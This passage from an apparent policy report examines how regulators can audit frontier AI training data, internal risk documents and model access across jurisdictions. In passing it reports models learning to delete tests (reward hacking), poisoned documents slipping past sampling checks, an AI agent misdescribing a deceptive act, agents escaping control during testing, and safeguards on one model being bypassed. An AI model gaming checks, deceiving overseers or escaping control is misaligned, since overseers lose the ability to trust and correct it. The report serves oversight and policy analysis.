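| Keywords or classifiers | 10% of all data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Collection records, for data the company gathered itself | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
| Permission to collect that data | 100 of those items | None that the owner had put off limits |
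| The company's assessments of its sources | 10% of the assessment records | No data used from a source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |

The appendix is marked "for reference", so companies have some freedom in how they meet the requirements. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

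If all 4,000 sampled documents were acceptable, an assessor could say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.075% of the corpus was unacceptable. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, up to about 7.5 million could still be unacceptable. A company can pass even if 160 of the 4,000 sampled items are unacceptable. If 250 documents had been planted in that corpus, a sample of 4,000 would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them.

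The automated check would be more likely to include planted documents, because a tenth of the data would almost certainly contain some of them, 25 on average. But the filter would still have to recognise them, and even if it flagged all 25, that many failures in a billion documents would not noticeably change a 98% pass rate. For rare and serious content, an assessor should investigate every document the filter flags instead of calculating a percentage.

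The standard also has different priorities from a safety case. Its 29 kinds of illegal or unhealthy content include subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. None specifically covers leaked test questions or technical knowledge about weapons, though separately, under the standard, companies should regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

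### What European summaries reveal and omit

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data instead of meeting a pass rate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning:

| Subject | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
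| Size | One of three bands for each type of data; the top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens" | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where available | Names of smaller ones; individual works |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for small companies | Other domains; individual pages |
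| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Who supplied it and what it contains |
| User data | Whether the company used it, and from which services | How much, and any examples |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | The prompts and the text itself |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the company removed it | What it found and how much the filters missed |

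The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The template has no field for leaked test questions, planted documents, or technical material that is dangerous but legal. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template properly, but it does not check individual works. A reviewer of a safety case would need to obtain much more information through the Commission's power to demand documents.

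The size bands show little about the largest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts Astra's training text in the top band, but Maynard, who collects these summaries, points out that the same band includes an open model with only three billion parameters.

Many developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI in January 2026. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. It graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's C and D+. Small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus got the best grades.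 The grades measure the quality of the summaries, so a high grade doesn't show that the training data is safe.

In August the lab had found no developer that named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for their domain names. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) began its entry in that field by describing the kinds of material it had collected.

### A locked room in San Francisco

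Outsiders have inspected OpenAI's training data in much more detail in a group of copyright cases in New York. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include The New York Times, asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct during the inspection. The motion is one side's account, and parts of the public version are blacked out.

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers' experts search the data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which the judge described as very tightly controlled. The publishers said that almost a dozen disruptions occurred in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down running searches.

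That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

The publishers now say OpenAI could have run such searches all along. They cite an OpenAI witness they questioned for a second time in April 2026, and an internal project called Giraffe, in which they say the company had already searched for their content. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the publishers had misunderstood the datasets and that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for.

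A similar dispute arose over records of ChatGPT's answers. Under a protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI would search two samples of five million rows each for the publishers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall". That search could miss a copied paragraph that contained none of these terms. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs and postponed a decision on penalties.

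A company that might owe damages has a strong reason to resist a search, so a safety regulator might meet less resistance. But the regulator could avoid several of these problems by making some demands before the inspection starts:

- Require a signed statement of which search tools the company has and which relevant searches it has already run.
- Agree on the software in advance, and save the results to a separate machine every day.
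- Include documents in the search that the reviewer already knows are in the data. If the search finds only 60 of 100, the reviewer should not treat an empty result on another question as proof that nothing is there.

### Data that did not come from the web

Later training shapes much of a model's behavior, but counts of web text leave it out. Anthropic's *Model training notice* explains that the model writes several answers to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Human ratings are few enough for people to check a large share of them. If a company had 100,000 ratings and each took two minutes to check, ten people could review them all in about two months. They could look for patterns, such as raters preferring answers that flatter the user, and compare the ratings with the instructions the company gave its raters.

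In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, so there is no fixed text to read. The company builds environments, each with a task, some tools and a program that scores the result. A reviewer should read the scoring program and try to cheat it. If the program rewards code for passing a set of tests, for instance, the model might learn to delete the tests. The reviewer should then read the highest-scoring attempts, since successful cheating will often score highly. Anthropic already monitors behaviour during training as part of its own checks for reward hacking.

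Synthetic text, which is written by another model, can pass on traits that a reviewer would not find by reading every word. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also showed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones. A reviewer therefore needs to know which model wrote the synthetic data and how that model behaved, so the field on synthetic data is one of the more useful in the EU's template.

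### Does filtering remove dangerous abilities?

A developer may argue that its model cannot help with biological weapons because it never learned the relevant material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the best evidence for this kind of claim. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on tests of that subject and about the same as the others on unrelated tests.

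The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, 16 steps or fewer were often enough to recover knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten. Teaching a model something it never learned seems to be much harder than restoring knowledge that training only suppressed. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about a model with a search engine.

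Other results are weaker. In 2025 Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a small model's training data. The model's score on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss, but the fine-tuned version described earlier outscored experts on one set of questions. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, it isn't possible to tell how much the filter helped.

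These results support filtering as one layer of protection. But filter records cannot replace tests of the model's abilities, particularly for a frontier model that might work out the missing steps from ordinary science.

### Proving which data a model learned from

All of this assumes that the developer shows the reviewer the real training data. A dishonest company could supply a cleaned copy. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data" to prevent this. A simple version works like this:

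1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of the data in the order the model will see it, and gives the hash to the reviewer.
2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints, along with the code and the random numbers it used.
3. Afterwards, the reviewer picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next on the declared data, and checks that the result matches, apart from small differences between hardware.

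Choi and colleagues added a check that needs less computation. A model briefly memorizes the data it was just trained on, so each checkpoint should predict the most recent data unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may not have used that data.

This method is better at exposing a large substitution than a handful of planted documents. Suppose the training run has 1,000 intervals and the reviewer repeats 10. If the developer swapped the data in 300 intervals, the reviewer has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer added undeclared documents to only one interval, the chance is 1%, and a few documents might change the weights too little to notice. Repeating 1% of the training would take about 1% of the original computing, which would cost about $5 million for a $500 million run.

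A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had trained on the committed data without showing the data to anyone. In 2024, researchers needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters, so the method is far from practical for a frontier model.

Without the developer's help, a reviewer can try to infer from a model's answers whether it was trained on a particular document. A 2024 study of models with up to 12 billion parameters found that such tests barely beat guessing in most cases, partly because each model was trained on most documents only about once.

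## Obtaining internal risk documents without discouraging candid writing

A reviewer needs a company's internal documents to learn what its staff knew when they released a model and why they went ahead, because even a full search of the training data would not show this. Even where no trade secrets are at stake, developers can argue against handing these documents over on the grounds that people who expect outsiders to read their doubts may stop writing them down.

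### What internal papers add

Suppose a company plans to hold back any model that solves more than 20% of a set of weapons tasks. A new model solves 25%, and the final risk assessment gives the limit as 30%. A reviewer who repeats the test will also get 25% and agree that the model passed. Only an earlier draft or an email would show that the company raised the limit after seeing the result. The company may have had a good reason, but the reviewer would need to see its reasoning to judge it.

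Internal papers can also show that an engineer objected to a release, that the company dropped a safeguard because it slowed the product down, or that someone caught a failure just before it caused harm. Boeing's 2012 simulator result, which never reached the FAA, was this kind of information.

Published reports sometimes reveal a decision without the debate behind it. According to GPT-6 Astra's system card, the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle choices like this, and that developers do not have to disclose them as choices. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements arise, so that every developer has to explain what it decided at each one. Reviewers could also use the list to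 work out which internal documents to request.

A reviewer does not need every kind of document equally:

| Document | What it can show | What a reviewer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final risk assessment | The official reasons for a decision and who approved it | The full, unredacted text, every time |
| Drafts | Limits that moved, findings that disappeared | The version the decision-makers read, and earlier ones if a limit or conclusion changed |
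| Staff messages | Dissent, near misses, what people knew on a given day | A search limited to a particular decision or incident |
| Legal advice | The company's view of its legal risk | Usually none of it, but all the test results and facts it discusses |

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer on a test report does not make the report privileged. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of everything the company has withheld, with dates, authors and subjects. If the list includes many engineering reports, the company may be claiming privilege too broadly.

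### The chilling argument

The argument is that a safety researcher who writes "this could kill people" helps colleagues make a better decision but also gives a future plaintiff a quotation to show the jury. If the company expects outsiders to see such sentences, its lawyers will tell staff to phone instead, soften their wording, or send everything through the legal department, which makes the written record less useful to everyone, including the reviewer.

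Suppose, with invented figures, that staff would write down 90 of 100 serious concerns if only colleagues could read them, but only 60 if a regulator could too. With access, the regulator could find 60 concerns instead of none, so it gains unless staff stop writing almost completely. The more serious problem with discouraging candid writing is that 30 concerns would no longer reach the company's own managers in writing, and one of those might have led them to stop a bad release.

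Who reads the document outside the company also matters. Staff may fear a plaintiff's lawyer or a journalist much more than a regulator who keeps the document confidential.

### Reports by individuals

The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from people reporting mistakes, often their own. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

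The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names, and it has received more than two million. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

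After a 2001 Danish law protected people who reported aviation incidents, reports from air traffic controllers jumped from about 15 a year to about 980. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection.

The evidence from hospitals is weaker. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send analyses of their errors to specialist organisations and largely keeps those analyses out of lawsuits, though patients can still get their medical records. In 2012 the health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients, mostly because they had not seen the events as something to report. The sample dates from 2008, before the Act's rules took effect, so it can't show whether the Act works, but it suggests that fear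 of lawsuits was not the main obstacle to reporting.

Some hospitals also claimed the Act's protection for records that regulators already required them to keep. In 2016 the health department issued guidance disallowing this.

### Deliberation inside organisations

A company needs a written analysis to decide whether to release a model, which puts it in a different position from a pilot who risks their own licence by reporting a mistake. The closest thing to a natural experiment on how disclosure affects deliberation comes from the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. A later study by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity,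 but it found that newer members prepared better too, and concluded that this benefit was probably larger.

The chilling effect on deliberation seems real but limited. However, the committee's members faced publicity rather than lawsuits, and they could not move their meetings to a private phone call.

American courts have mostly been sceptical of the argument that disclosure discourages candid safety reviews. In 1970 a federal court refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of hospital meetings about a patient's death, and other courts developed a privilege for "self-critical analysis" from this ruling. Few now accept it for ordinary safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a shipping company to produce its safety committee's minutes, reasoning that companies have strong reasons to review safety anyway because accidents cost them money.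 Another appeals court had observed in *FTC v. TRW* (1980) that courts seemed to uniformly reject the privilege when a government agency wanted the documents, so an AI developer could not count on the privilege to keep a risk assessment from a regulator.

Banks have more protection than AI developers when they share documents with regulators. Courts recognise a privilege for bank examination files. It covers examiners' opinions and banks' replies but not plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. Since 2006 a bank has also been able to give its regulator legally privileged papers without losing the privilege against anyone else. Most courts would not extend this rule to other companies, so an AI developer that showed its lawyers' advice to a regulator might have to show it to plaintiffs as well. Congress could protect AI developers with a similar clause. Such protection does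 not guarantee candour, since JPMorgan had it in 2012 and still left its loss-making trades out of routine reports.

The most recent evidence that disclosure discourages candid writing comes from Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the company's research on how its products affected teenagers. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that, according to current and former employees, Meta's lawyers began after the leak to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Researchers were reportedly advised to involve lawyers, so that their messages would be privileged, or to describe findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold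 some of its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers, because privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the conversations were routine and that no findings had been deleted.

If the employees are right, exposure did make Meta's researchers write less freely. But the lawyers were useful for this because privilege already existed, and a wider privilege would have made the results easier to hide.

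Broad protection for internal documents could have kept evidence of the tobacco industry's conduct hidden. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". For another three decades, the industry publicly denied that nicotine was addictive. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed clearing scientific papers out of the company's files as "deadwood" and advised that staff should make no notes about it. Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry, which began in 1994, eventually brought out more than 30 million pages, including about 39,000 documents that the companies had claimed were privileged.

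Tobacco executives and scientists kept writing damning documents for decades while people were suing their employers. Nobody knows how much they left unwritten, so this does not refute the argument that disclosure discourages candid writing. It does show that the usual remedy, keeping internal documents from outsiders, can protect a company that is lying.

The case for shielding individuals who report problems is therefore much stronger than the case for shielding a company's deliberations. The evidence supports limiting who besides the reviewer may use documents recording those deliberations, but not preventing the reviewer from reading them.

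### Designs and their abuses

| Design | Strength | Abuse it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to keep specified records | Does not depend on goodwill; a missing record is itself a violation | Bland forms for the regulator while the real discussion moves to phone calls |
| Use limit that bars evidence from lawsuits | Reduces the fear of liability without blinding the reviewer | Companies put damaging facts in the protected file to keep them from victims |
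| Confidential filing | Protects trade secrets and details of weak safeguards | Nobody outside can tell whether the regulator ignored a warning |
| Interviews | Reach what nobody wrote down | Coached answers, or a company lawyer in the room |
| Whistleblower channel | Reaches what managers are hiding | Companies restrict who knows about a problem; a few reports are mistaken or malicious |
| Penalties for false statements | Cheap, and can cover every document | Vague wording, or silence |

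The law can require people to record dissent and can limit how some records are used in lawsuits. In the United States, auditors of public companies must document disagreements within their team about important conclusions, along with any evidence against them, and keep the file for seven years. Their regulator's inspection files are exempt from discovery in civil suits, but the auditors' own papers are not. In aviation, plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings.

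A similar arrangement for frontier AI would require a decision record for each major release. The record would list the limits and when the company set them, the safeguards it considered and rejected, any objections and the replies to them, and the person who approved the release. The regulator's copy, and any analysis written for the regulator, could not be used in lawsuits. The company's original records would get no new protection. This would still discourage some candid writing, but a company could not hide a fact by filing it with the regulator.

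A reviewer could check the written record by asking five people separately what the strongest objection to the release was. If the company holds millions of messages, AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The reviewer would need to compare the summaries with samples of the originals, because one of METR's AI agents misdescribed a deceptive act during the inquiry at OpenAI.

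### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 27 March.

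| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
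| Sharing them with other agencies | No express rule | At the office's discretion; it must consider telling the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. Neither law gives the receiving office an express right to see the assessment behind a summary. The main record-keeping duty lasts five years and covers only text that a company has redacted from its published documents. It does not cover drafts, dissent or rejected safeguards. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) similarly complains that developers must report incidents but have no rule on what evidence to preserve.

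An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have gone further than the state's current law. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols, with a dated record of every revision, and to give the attorney general access. New York can still add some of these requirements by regulation, because its new office may impose further reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

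California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Internal documents are the natural way to test good faith because they show what the company believed at the time. But the penalty is small, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just passes the revenue threshold.

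SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

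An engineer on a product team who notices the same danger may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them, but mainly for reporting violations of law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The AI law protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, so an employee who confides in an embedded team of outside evaluators from METR or Apollo could not rely on its whistleblower protections.

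Developers publish some risk reports, and outsiders sometimes read the full versions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's unredacted reports have corrected at least one public misimpression, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But even an unredacted report leaves out any arguments cut during editing. Publication also depends on the developer keeping its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the commitment was part of OpenAI's safety framework, breaking it could also violate SB 53.

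Another gap is that SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

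### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to get OpenAI's documents using his general powers. His office announced a formal investigation in August and an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. By this account, OpenAI handed over no internal deliberations. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered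 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It also provides a second way to obtain the documents through discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. In California a plaintiff can usually demand documents ten days after serving the defendant, which then has 30 days to respond. OpenAI would have to identify the documents it withheld as privileged, and its staff would have to answer questions under oath. A judge could punish the company for hiding evidence. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure, discovery has already produced diary entries by the company's president, Greg Brockman.

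Disputes over what OpenAI must produce could still last for months. Discovery also covers only what is relevant to the suit, so the state could ask who knew that the test environment was leaking but would struggle to justify demanding every draft of a biological risk assessment. And discovery is the kind of access most likely to discourage candid writing, because the reader is an opponent looking for sentences that would damage the company.

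A settlement might give the state more lasting access than a verdict. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required tobacco companies to keep their documents open to the public for ten years. California could ask OpenAI for something narrower, such as a decision record for each new model and a reviewer with the right to read it.

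## When a regulator asks for a model held in another country

California can demand OpenAI's files because the company is based there. The European Commission can fine OpenAI, but the company's models, most of the people who built them and the records of their work are in the United States. The US government can forbid OpenAI to share the models and records, and in June 2026 it showed how quickly it could impose such a ban.

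### The dispute over Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations received it under Project Glasswing, for defensive work only. The UK AI Security Institute could test the model, but EU bodies could not.

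The Commission asked for access, but *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that on 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to it. Within days, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer, but Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that it could not yet tell journalists which EU body would receive the model.

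Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco in late May, and Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on security. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reports that they also discussed how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it switched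 off both models for all customers.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but four members of Congress from both parties also wanted to know whether other models had the same ability. In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the controls.

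On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter against the reported technique.

ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, about three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

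Britain's earlier access did not last either. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in September without giving a reason, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). A month later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If the report is right, the US government may have been responsible for the refusal.

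The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but by early December the Commission had not ordered access to Mythos. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's planned investigations think the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

### Using a model and evaluating it

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for defenders protecting their own systems. ENISA has the third kind of access to Mythos. Its staff can use the model to find flaws in European software and get them repaired.

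ENISA can learn something about the model's abilities this way, but reviewing a safety case requires different permissions. Terms that allow only defensive use could forbid attacks on the model's safeguards, and an agency looking for flaws in its own software does not need the company's test records. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing.

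RUSI also says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. That may be one reason ENISA, which cannot fine them under the AI Act, received the models first.

### When showing something counts as an export

American export rules cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a company let a German inspector read controlled training code in San Francisco, it would legally be exporting the code to Germany. The company would need a licence only if it would need one to send the same code to Germany.

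Model weights probably count as technology under export controls, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. But they were not on the ordinary export control list in June. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Published weights are generally outside the controls.

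Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies, but that no earlier one had been nearly as broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers:

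- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter was weakest on remote use. Someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

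The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could extract some of a model's abilities without touching its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. However, the Harvard essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. That seems a good answer for ordinary users, but it would be less convincing for a reviewer whose interface exposes activations and gradients, because these reveal much more about how the model works.

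No court ruled on any of this. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned. Members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in section 4817. According to S&P Global, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that Commerce can restrict access again.

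Test results might contain controlled technical data even if the model itself needs no licence. For example, a transcript might include model output with instructions for building part of a weapon. A table of scores would be much easier to share.

### Whether foreign law excuses a refusal

The controls ended a month before the EU's powers began, so Anthropic never faced contradictory orders. Had they lasted, the Commission could have ordered access to Mythos 5 while Commerce prohibited it. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine for refusing would be €600 million. A wilful breach of American export law can bring a criminal fine of $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. The risk of prison would give staff a strong reason to obey the American order, even if the company would lose more money by refusing the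 Commission.

The AI Act has no exception for companies whose own government forbids them to comply. The nearest defence comes from EU competition law, which can excuse a company if legislation left it no choice in how it acted. A licence requirement leaves some choice, because the company can apply for a licence. The Commission could reasonably insist that the company apply promptly, ask for the narrowest permission that would allow the review, and hand over everything that does not need a licence.

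If the US government still refused, the Commission would have to consider whether a large fine was proportionate. The refusal might excuse the developer, but it would not support the safety case. If the other legal conditions were met, the Commission could restrict the model without fining the developer, because nobody had been able to check an important claim.

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop an American court from ordering a party to produce it. When a foreign secrecy law forbids disclosure, American judges decide whether to order it anyway by weighing how important the documents are, whether they can get the information elsewhere, and what each country has at stake.

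China's restrictions are more general than the June letter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its licence to operate. The law does not define a law enforcement body, and the Chinese term can include administrative regulators, so a developer would be taking a risk by assuming that the AI Office is not one.

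Article 36 could therefore affect the Chinese developers that received the AI Office's binding requests. The Commission can study many of their models without help because the weights are public. But it would need the companies' cooperation, and possibly the Chinese government's, to see training records or internal risk assessments.

### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit files

The United States had a long dispute of this kind with China. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, including foreign ones. For more than a decade, Beijing refused to allow full inspections of auditors in mainland China, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million in sales.

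In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a foreign government's position prevented the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, American regulators had to ban trading in the company's shares. The ban applied even if the company and its auditor wanted to cooperate. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

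The US and Chinese governments signed an agreement on audit inspections in August 2022. The PCAOB said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and question staff directly. Beijing described a more restrictive arrangement, in which inspectors would get the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews.

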